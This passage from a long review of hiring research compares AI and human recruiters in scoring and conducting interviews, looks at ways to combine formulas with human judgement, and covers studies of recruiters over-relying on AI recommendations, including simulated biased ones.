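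Out-of-date LinkedIn profiles could also distort the results. Avery and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people who had reacted to a LinkedIn post in the previous year, and the AI still predicted new jobs better than the recruiters did. The same check for leaving unemployment is hard to interpret because it includes 401 people, when they should be a subset of the 292 in the original analysis.

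### First impressions, time of day and bunched scores

Avery and colleagues tested three explanations for the recruiters' weaker predictions. The first was anchoring, in which an early impression pulls later judgements towards it. The recruiters' ratings of the first answer correlated above .80 with their ratings of each later answer. For the AI, the correlations were between .49 and .56.

When ratings are this similar, the later questions are nearly redundant. If all five ratings are equally valid and correlate .82 with each other, averaging them raises validity by only 8 percent over a single rating. At a correlation of .52, the increase is 27 percent. In line with this, the recruiters' ability to predict new jobs barely improved as Avery and colleagues added questions to the analysis, while the AI's improved steadily. A little of the AI's improvement would be expected by chance, because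 adding even a random predictor raises the explained variance by about .1 percentage points in a sample of 800.

However, a general impression of the candidate, perhaps from voice and manner, fits the correlations at least as well as anchoring on the first answer does. If each recruiter had compared every answer with the first, the correlations with the first should have been the strongest, but the recruiters' ratings of later answers correlated with each other at least as strongly. An employer could test this by having a different recruiter rate each answer.

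The second explanation is the time of day. Each recruiter rated about 250 interviews over 15 days in random order. Their scores were low in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off and rose again in the evening. The scores also predicted new jobs less well as the day went on. The AI's scores are flat in the corresponding chart, but that chart uses the times when the recruiters rated each interview, so the flat line mainly confirms that equally good candidates came up at all hours. With only four recruiters, one who had poorer judgement and tended to work late could produce some of the decline in accuracy.

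The third is rating compression, the habit of using only part of a scale. Nearly half of the recruiters' scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, while the AI's scores were spread out in a bell curve. Recruiters who used more of the scale tended to make better predictions, but a comparison of four recruiters is very weak evidence.

Bunching reduces accuracy less than one might expect. A bell-shaped score would keep 80 percent of its correlation with the outcome even if an employer reduced it to "above average" or "below average". Bunching does more harm at the top of the list, where the employer has to choose. So many candidates tied near the top of the recruiters' ranking that the cutoffs for the best tenth and the best quarter were the same score. An employer who wanted only the best tenth would have needed some other way to choose among about a quarter of the candidates.

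### Women and minority candidates

The AI scored women .25 standard deviations higher than men. The recruiters scored men .11 higher than women, though that gap could be due to chance. Compared with white and Asian candidates, Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander candidates scored .19 higher with the AI and .14 lower with the recruiters. These comparisons are within each type of job, so more women applying to be content creators doesn't explain them.

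| | All interviewed | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter | AI's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% | 42% |
| Black, Hispanic, Native American or Pacific Islander | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

The make-up of the recruiters' shortlist was close to that of the candidate pool, while the AI's shortlist differed more. This does not show which was fairer, because women may have given better answers. In a separate analysis of the unstandardized scores, controlling for candidates' backgrounds halved the gap between men's and women's AI scores.

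The LinkedIn outcomes also can't show whether women fully deserved the AI's higher scores. If they did, the AI score's coefficient of .072 implies that women would find new jobs only 1.8 percentage points more often than men, a difference that would take many thousands of candidates to detect. Avery and colleagues found that the AI score predicted new jobs about equally well for men and women, and for minority and other candidates, but those estimates are also imprecise.

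### Automated scores and supervisors' ratings

Industrial psychologists have checked automated scores against job performance. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies of machine learning in hiring. In one, Liff and colleagues (2024) scored automated video interviews for a range of jobs and employers, and the scores predicted supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance workers. Other studies did the same with written and spoken answers to assessment exercises.

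Campion compares these predictions with those from mental ability tests, which he puts at about .20 before corrections and .40 after. The .40 depends on the large corrections that Sackett's group rejected. Correcting the .20 only for noise in supervisors' ratings, with a reliability of .60, gives .26. Structured interviews rated by people average .32 before corrections, so these results give no reason to think that software predicts job performance better than a trained interviewer. They don't show that it predicts worse, because the two averages come from different interviews and jobs. To compare them properly, researchers would need to have recruiters and software rate the same interviews, then check both sets of scores against supervisors' ratings.

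Campion concludes that software scores interviews as well as people do, partly because its scores correlate with human ratings as strongly as human ratings correlate with each other (around .60). If so, the software should be about as accurate as one more human rater, and much cheaper. But the correlation can be weaker with a new group of raters, as in Avery's study, where it was .43.

Campion also writes that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity and bias. A model's scores don't vary with mood or tiredness, but they can reproduce errors in the ratings it learned from. He is more cautious about cheating. Candidates taking remote tests can now ask a language model for answers, so scores may predict performance less well than they did before.

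### Language models as raters

The tool in Avery's study needed more than 125,000 rated interviews. An employer can instead give a general-purpose language model an answer and a scoring guide and ask for a score. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) tested this approach on conversations that assessed conflict resolution and project management skills. Two human experts agreed moderately well, with kappas between .45 and .64 even after several rounds of training, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they did with each other. The conversations were not job interviews, however, and agreement with experts does not show that the scores predict job performance.

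*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) collected 4,600 ratings from nine leading language models on ten interview questions about past behaviour, for three companies and two levels of seniority. The models effectively used only about two points of a five-point scale. Repeated ratings from the same model were also unreliable. An employer can reduce that noise by averaging many ratings of each answer, which costs little with software, but averaging does not remove errors that the model makes every time.

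Language models may also share the human habits that Avery and colleagues blame for the recruiters' weaker predictions. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) found that when language models rated one person's performance at a time without clear objective standards, their ratings clustered near the middle of the scale and were too generous, like those of human raters. When the models rated several people at once, their ratings were more spread out and more accurate. In hiring, however, rating candidates together may make a candidate's score depend on who else is in the batch.

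AI scores can therefore bunch together, as human scores do. The platform's tool avoided this largely because it used a regression, which produces a continuous number. A language model limited to whole numbers from 1 to 5 can easily give mostly 3s and 4s.

### AI that asks the questions

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested whether an AI interviewer draws out better information than a human one. They ran the experiment at a recruitment company in the Philippines that hires customer service staff for large American and European firms. From March to June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

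The voice agent told applicants that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, rated the interview and decided whether to make an offer.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference |
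|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 87 | 97 | 12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | 17% |

All three differences are far larger than chance would produce. Of the company's recruiters, 61 percent had expected the AI's interviews to be worse.

The third row reflects differences that arose before people started work. The AI interviews led to more offers, and a larger share of the people who accepted one started. Of those who started, 82 percent in both groups were still there after a month. Those who left did so for similar reasons, and employers initiated about 41 percent of the departures in each group.

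If recruiters had simply become more lenient, the additional hires would probably be worse. The equal retention rates are weak evidence against leniency. Even if only 70 percent of the additional hires had stayed, the overall rate would have dropped by about two percentage points, which a study of this size could easily miss. According to the abstract of the revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

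Differences between the interview transcripts may explain why offers rose. Half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters more often ended an interview early because an applicant seemed not to meet a requirement. Applicants interviewed by the AI also did more of what predicted offers in human interviews, such as having longer exchanges with the interviewer. They asked fewer questions, and asking more questions had predicted rejection.

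In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian attributes the results to better "signal extraction", meaning that the AI's interviews reveal more of what matters for the job. The revision adds that human interviewers carry out the same task differently, which makes the information they collect noisier. That fits the low agreement between interviewers who see a candidate separately.

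Some of the gain might come from separating interviewing from judging, rather than from the AI itself. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted, while a recruiter who had not taken part judged the AI's. If so, a company could get that part of the gain by having one recruiter interview and another decide. The recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They scored those interviews higher, but gave the interview score less weight and the language test more when they decided on offers. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the recruitment company after the study ended.

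### An AI interview added to a résumé

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied an AI that interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, including a short coding task for technical jobs. The AI then gives recruiters a report that rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Two of the four researchers work for micro1, which sells the AI.

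The larger of the two experiments, first reported in July 2025, drew 36,838 applications for one junior software job. After the researchers removed people who had applied more than once, 34,493 applicants remained. They randomly assigned 8,957 to ordinary résumé screening and invited the other 25,536 to an AI interview, which a quarter of them completed. Recruiters then chose 35 finalists from each group. A hiring manager interviewed all 70 without knowing which group each came from.

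Fifty-four percent of the finalists from the AI group passed (19 people), compared with 34 percent of the other finalists (12 people). With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. Adjusting for résumé scores and other characteristics made the difference somewhat larger and statistically significant.

The smaller experiment better isolates the value of the report. All 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether recruiters saw the report or only the résumé and a résumé score. When recruiters had the report, 46 percent of finalists passed the blind final interview, compared with 29 percent when they didn't. Recruiters with the report chose candidates with lower résumé scores but higher skill ratings. About 54 percent of the finalists the AI rated as skilled passed in each group, so the report apparently helped by getting more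 such candidates onto the shortlist.

The AI interview is useful partly because it checks applicants' claims. In the larger experiment, 21 percent of the people who completed the interview had listed a required technology on their résumé but got the lowest rating for it. An independent software developer who reviewed 60 transcripts without seeing the AI's ratings agreed with them on 96 percent of the skills.

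These experiments compare an AI interview with no interview at that stage. They show that 40 minutes of relevant questions add information to a résumé, but not that the AI rates answers better than a person would. A human interviewer asking the same questions might do the same, at a much higher cost. The outcome measured was another interviewer's verdict, and Aka and colleagues had no data on performance or retention after hiring.

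### Applicants who never finish the interview

An AI or recorded interview also changes the pool of applicants. In Avery's experiment, 85 percent of applicants in a control group clicked to confirm they were still interested. Of 94 people invited to a live online interview, 68 percent took part. Only 40 percent of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, and women were five percentage points less likely to do so than men. Applicants with the best résumé scores dropped out about as often as the rest.

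AI scoring was not the main deterrent, since telling applicants that an AI would rate them instead of a person lowered completion by only three percentage points, which could be chance. In a separate survey of 606 potential applicants, people thought a recorded interview was less fair than a live one and that the employer had invited more applicants to it. A live interview with an AI may deter fewer people than a recorded one. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78 percent of applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, though 5 percent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI.

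Losing applicants makes an employer less selective. Suppose 100 people apply for five jobs. If 68 of them take part in a live interview, the employer hires the top 7 percent of those interviewed, and the gain is 1.90 × r standard deviations of performance, where r is the interview's validity. If only 40 complete a recorded interview, the employer hires the top 12.5 percent, and the gain is 1.65 × r. The recorded interview would need a validity about 15 percent higher to produce the same gain, assuming that the people who drop out are as good as those who stay. The recorded interview may still be worth using if the employer can't afford 68 live interviews.

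Dropping out may also reflect how much people want a new job. Aka and colleagues checked LinkedIn five months later and found that 16 percent of those who had skipped the AI interview had a new job, compared with 21 percent of those who had taken it and failed and 23 percent of those who had passed. Taking the interview was a stronger sign of a new job than passing it. This is another reason for caution about Avery's results, because an AI score that is higher for keener candidates would predict new jobs on LinkedIn even if it were unrelated to how well they work.

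## Putting human ratings and a score together

An employer that has both a screener's rating and a computed score for each candidate can combine them in several ways. It can enter both into a formula, show the score to a manager and let her decide, let the manager adjust the formula's result within limits, or average several people's ratings before adding the score. Some of these designs predict performance less well than the score alone.

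### When a second predictor helps

Suppose a score has validity r₁, a human rating has validity r₂, and the two correlate ρ. If both are in standard units and the rating counts w times as much as the score, their total has a validity of

(r₁ + w·r₂) / √(1 + w² + 2·w·ρ)

When performance is standardized, the validity of the total of the rating and the score is the total's covariance with performance divided by the total's standard deviation. In an invented example, the score has a validity of .35, the rating has a validity of .20, and the two correlate at .40.

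| Weight of the rating | Validity of the total |
|---|---|
| None (score alone) | .35 |
| A quarter of the score's | .36 |
| Half of the score's | .35 |
| Equal to the score's | .33 |
| Twice the score's | .29 |
| Rating alone | .20 |

With equal weights, the total's validity is .55/√2.8 = .33, so adding the rating makes the forecast worse than using the score alone, which has a validity of .35. The best weight for the rating is (r₂ − ρ·r₁)/(r₁ − ρ·r₂) = .06/.27, or about a fifth of the score's weight, and it raises the validity to .36. An employer hiring the top fifth of applicants would gain less than .01 standard deviations of performance from the rating, which would hardly cover the cost of the interviewer's time.

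The rating adds so little because it overlaps with the score. A rating that was only a noisy copy of the score would still have a validity of .40 × .35 = .14, so only validity above .14 reflects new information. If the rating's validity were also .35, equal weights would give .42, and hiring the top fifth would gain .59 standard deviations instead of the .49 from the score alone. At this level of overlap, the rating needs a validity above about .24 for equal weights to beat the score alone.

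Adding an interview rating to a test score can raise or lower validity. In the 2022 estimates by Sackett's group, a cognitive test has a validity of .31. If interviews correlate .35 with the test, adding an unstructured interview at equal weight lowers validity to .30, while adding a structured interview raises it to .44, slightly above the structured interview's own .42.

### The four designs on the same numbers

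The table covers the first design, a rating in a formula. In the second, a manager sees the score and decides for herself. Suppose she gives the score and her own rating equal weight on average, and her final judgements correlate .80 with that equally weighted total, about the average consistency in lens-model studies. Her validity is then .80 × .33 = .26. If her average weights were the best possible ones, it would be .28. To match the score alone with the best weights, she would need a consistency of .98. Seeing the score therefore makes her more accurate than her unaided .20, but the employer would still do better to follow the score. (Her rating already includes whatever she knows about the candidate that the score misses.)

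A screener does less harm to the quality of hires if the shortlist is based on the score and she chooses only from it. Suppose 100 people apply for five jobs. Hiring the five with the highest scores would gain .72 standard deviations of performance, and hiring the five she rates highest would gain .41. Shortlisting the ten with the highest scores and letting her choose five of them would gain about .69. Meijer and colleagues describe this as a reasonable compromise when there are many candidates, because most of those who pass the first step are good.

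Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, prove that when a manager hires from an algorithm's shortlist, the average quality of hires falls as the two agree more, if the accuracy of each stays the same. In the example, the gain would be about .77 if the screener's ratings were unrelated to the score, .73 if they correlated .20, and .69 at the original .40. Only the first two improve on hiring by score alone. The theorem holds for correlations below the ratio of the lower validity to the higher, which is .57 here.

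An employer choosing between two equally accurate scores should therefore take the one that agrees less with its managers. A score trained to copy managers' past choices adds little to their judgement, even if it could replace them at lower cost. This rule applies only when the scores are equally accurate, since a random score would also agree little with managers but would be useless. Parasurama and Ipeirotis also did not check hire quality against job performance. They used records of 799,000 applicants to eight American technology companies to study how shortlists with equal numbers of men and women affect who reaches the final stages. They estimated that screeners' and hiring managers' evaluations correlate .43 on average, ranging from .35 in legal and public relations jobs to .49 in finance among the named categories. They estimated both sets of evaluations with models that read the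 same résumés, so the estimates leave out anything managers learn only by talking to candidates.

In the third design, the manager adjusts the formula's result within limits. The table shows that the total is at least as accurate as the score alone when her opinion has at most half the score's weight. A higher weight can make it less accurate, so a limit helps.

The fourth design averages independent raters. If four interviewers each have a validity of .20 and their ratings correlate .44, the average of their ratings has a validity of .26. The average also correlates more strongly with the score, at .53 instead of .40, because averaging reduces each rater's own noise and keeps what the raters have in common, including what they share with the score. Weighting the average rating and the score equally gives a validity of .35, and the best weights give .36. With three more interviewers, equal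 weighting no longer does worse than the score alone, but even the best weights add almost nothing to the score's validity.

### Impressions entered as a number

A formula can include an overall impression as well as separate ratings. Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman (2000), in *Making decisions from an interview*, compared interviewers' global judgements with a rule that combined their ratings of separate qualities, using a large database of structured interviews that also contained a later outcome. The rule predicted the outcome more accurately. Using both was more accurate still, so the global judgements must have contained information that the separate ratings missed.

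In Meijer and colleagues' example of five candidates for a middle-management job, the decision maker gives each candidate an overall rating from 1 to 5, and the rule adds it to the four other scores. The strongest candidate is rated only 2.5, lower than three of the others, but still comes first with 19.5 points. The rating swaps the third- and fourth-placed candidates. Meijer and colleagues expect this design to be about as accurate as a rule without the overall rating, provided the rating doesn't get a large weight. They value the design mainly because it gives decision makers a sense of control.

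Whether an overall impression improves a forecast depends, as before, on how much it overlaps with the separate ratings. At the two companies that Yu and Kuncel studied, the assessors' overall ratings had an average validity of .15, and the sum of their separate ratings had .24. If the two correlated .71, as in the police assessment centre, an overall rating that predicted performance only through its overlap with the sum would have a validity of .17. The actual ratings did no better than that, so they would add nothing to the sum. The interviewers studied by Ganzach and colleagues evidently formed impressions that overlapped less with their ratings or were more accurate. An employer can find out whether its own interviewers' impressions add anything only by recording both the overall rating and the sum before it hires.

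### What adjusting the formula costs

Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions*, compared several designs. Their 269 online participants, all with hiring experience, each made 40 predictions of job performance from a cognitive test score, a conscientiousness score and a rating from an unstructured interview.

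| How participants made the predictions | Average validity | Gain from hiring the top fifth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| In their heads | .16 | .22 |
| By adjusting a formula's prediction as they saw fit | .28 | .39 |
| By choosing percentage weights for a formula of their own | .31 | .43 |
| By following the given formula strictly | .36 | .50 |

When people adjusted the formula's predictions, validity fell by .08. One would expect that loss if their adjustments contained no useful information and their final predictions correlated about .78 with the formula's. They were still much more accurate than people who combined the information in their heads, achieving 60 percent of the formula's advantage over that group. People who chose their own weights achieved 75 percent. Choosing weights probably reduced validity less because the same weights then applied to every candidate.

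Participants who kept some freedom expected others to credit them with more personal control over the decision (by .96 standard deviations) and more competence (by .77). They were only slightly more willing to use the method (by .28), and the interval around that estimate extends to zero.

*The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2021) reports two earlier experiments in which students predicted applicants' first-year university grades. The 150 students in the first could adjust a statistical model's predictions freely, and the 192 in the second could adjust them only within limits. In both experiments, students felt much less autonomy when they had to imagine following a model they could not change, and about equally free under all the other methods. People therefore seem not to mind a limit much. Its effect on accuracy is less clear,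 because each student judged only five or ten applicants per method. The model's own predictions were always better than the students'.

A third experiment, *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use* (Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues, 2021), tested whether people adjust a rule's predictions less once they know why rules work. In it, 171 people, mostly students, predicted the first-year grades of 20 psychology applicants, and did the same for another 20 a month later. They saw each applicant's school grades, admission test score and personal statement, along with the prediction of a rule whose forecasts correlated .50 with actual grades. Some participants first watched a ten-minute video on why rules predict better than judgement, and some could earn up to €5 for accuracy.

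On average, people who had watched the video strayed from the rule by .39 grade points on a ten-point scale, and the others by .52. Those who had watched it also predicted more accurately that day. A month later, they still strayed less, but their predictions were no longer noticeably more accurate. Over the two sessions, every group's predictions correlated less strongly with grades than the rule's did. The correlation was lower by .10 in the group with both video and payment, by .16 with the video alone, and by .19 in the other two groups.

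Participants also misjudged how closely they followed the rule. Their reported use of it correlated only −.40 with their distance from it in the first session and −.48 in the second. An employer can therefore learn more about whether its managers use a formula by comparing their decisions with the formula's than by asking them.

### Why few employers use a rule

Holistic judgement remains the norm despite this evidence. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic and mechanical combination in psychological assessment*, surveyed 323 psychologists and human resources staff in several Western countries and ran two focus groups. Many respondents mostly combined information in their heads, usually as a team. The most common reasons for not using a rule were that none was available and that the people affected would not accept one. Some did not turn their impressions into numbers, which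 a rule requires, and others did not believe the research.

Respondents also thought the best decisions come from combining judgement and rules. Ganzach and colleagues' result supports this if a formula combines the two. It does not support letting a manager see the formula's result and then decide, which is how participants in Neumann's experiments lost accuracy. The team discussions that many respondents relied on also lose part of the benefit of averaging, unless everyone rates the candidate before the discussion.

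Personal motives matter too. Managers who only apply a formula may fear looking replaceable, which psychologists call the threat of technological unemployment. Decision makers also feel that a rule takes away their autonomy and professional status. Many believe they can learn from their mistakes and spot the cases where a rule is wrong, but employers have little chance to learn this in hiring because they get feedback late or not at all.

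Respondents who used rules did so mainly to predict better. Practitioners said that training and tools that do the arithmetic for them would help. The video experiment suggests that the effect of a single training session wears off, at least for accuracy. According to a summary by IOPS, a Dutch graduate school for psychometrics, Neumann's doctoral thesis found that autonomy was the more effective remedy. People with some say in the design or use of an algorithm were more positive about it and made better decisions than people without an algorithm.

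### How hard recruiters work when the score is good

All these designs assume that the person makes the same effort however good the score is. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua argued that a better score may make her try less. In his model, a recruiter checks a recommendation only if it is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort. If her threshold is a 20 percent chance of error, she will check an AI that is right 75 percent of the time but follow one that is right 85 percent of the time without checking. If checking always reveals the truth, she makes better decisions with the worse AI.

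Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 freelance recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, and told recruiters to select on mathematical ability alone, so he knew the right answer in every case. He gave some recruiters no recommendations. The rest received recommendations from one of three AIs, and he told them how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 of the applications with feedback. The results cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

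| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85 percent accurate AI were less accurate than those with the 75 percent accurate one. The gap in correct decisions is only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence, the gap is about 0.2 points and borderline significant. The evidence on effort is stronger, but it doesn't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Those with the weaker AI spent 10 seconds longer, though they didn't open significantly more of the application.

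A firm would probably care more about how recruiters using the AI compare with the AI alone. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI were right 74 percent of the time, so the firm would have made far fewer mistakes by following the AI without them. Even recruiters with near-perfect advice rejected it often enough to get 15 percent of decisions wrong. The model doesn't predict this because it assumes that a recruiter who checks is always right, but recruiters working alone were right only 72 percent of the time. Giving recruiters a deliberately worse AI would not have helped here, and would make sense only where a careful person can be more accurate than the AI.

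The rates at which recruiters followed the AI also look odd. Taken literally, they imply that recruiters with the 75 percent AI caught about 95 percent of its errors but rejected nearly a third of its correct recommendations. Dell'Acqua told these recruiters that its errors were mostly close calls, where people should find it hardest to improve on the AI. The difference between the rates for the weaker and stronger AIs is credible, but the exact rates may not be.

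Experienced recruiters were more willing to trust their own judgement, so they gained more than inexperienced recruiters from the weaker AI and less from the near-perfect one. But their gain from the weaker AI was only about three percentage points. A score can also help when it gives recruiters information they would otherwise lack, as the AI interview report did in the experiment by Aka and colleagues.

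### Recruiters who follow a biased score

Employers often keep a person in charge to catch biased recommendations, which is harder than catching random errors. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper. In each of 1,526 screening tasks, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates, whose names and club memberships signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly these favoured one group.

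Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favored a group, they chose that group up to 90 percent of the time. They followed the AI whether its bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports that even people who thought the AI was poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions.

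Two features of the experiment probably raise these numbers. First, the researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality, so the AI's recommendation was one of the few things that set candidates apart, and following it didn't mean passing over an obviously better person. Second, the participants weren't professional recruiters, despite Norton's headline, although those with hiring experience behaved no differently. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, which is a useful effect but small compared with the AI's.

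Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected many good recommendations, while Wilson's participants accepted many bad ones. The most likely reason is that Dell'Acqua's recruiters had their own opinions about who was good at mathematics and learned from feedback how often the AI was wrong. A reviewer with no firm view of the candidates has little basis for rejecting a recommendation.

The EU AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk (*BiasLab*, 2026). It will require employers to assign oversight of the software to trained people who can override it and who know the danger of relying on it too much. An amendment postponed these duties for hiring tools to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

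In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, members of Wilson's team argue that such rules fall short because their participants could not reliably recognize the bias they were passing on. An employer can at least measure whether its own reviewers correct the software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a way to do this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters may use or ignore a list of recommended candidates. The study compares the gender balance of the candidates the software recommends, those recruiters keep from its list, and those they add through their own searches.
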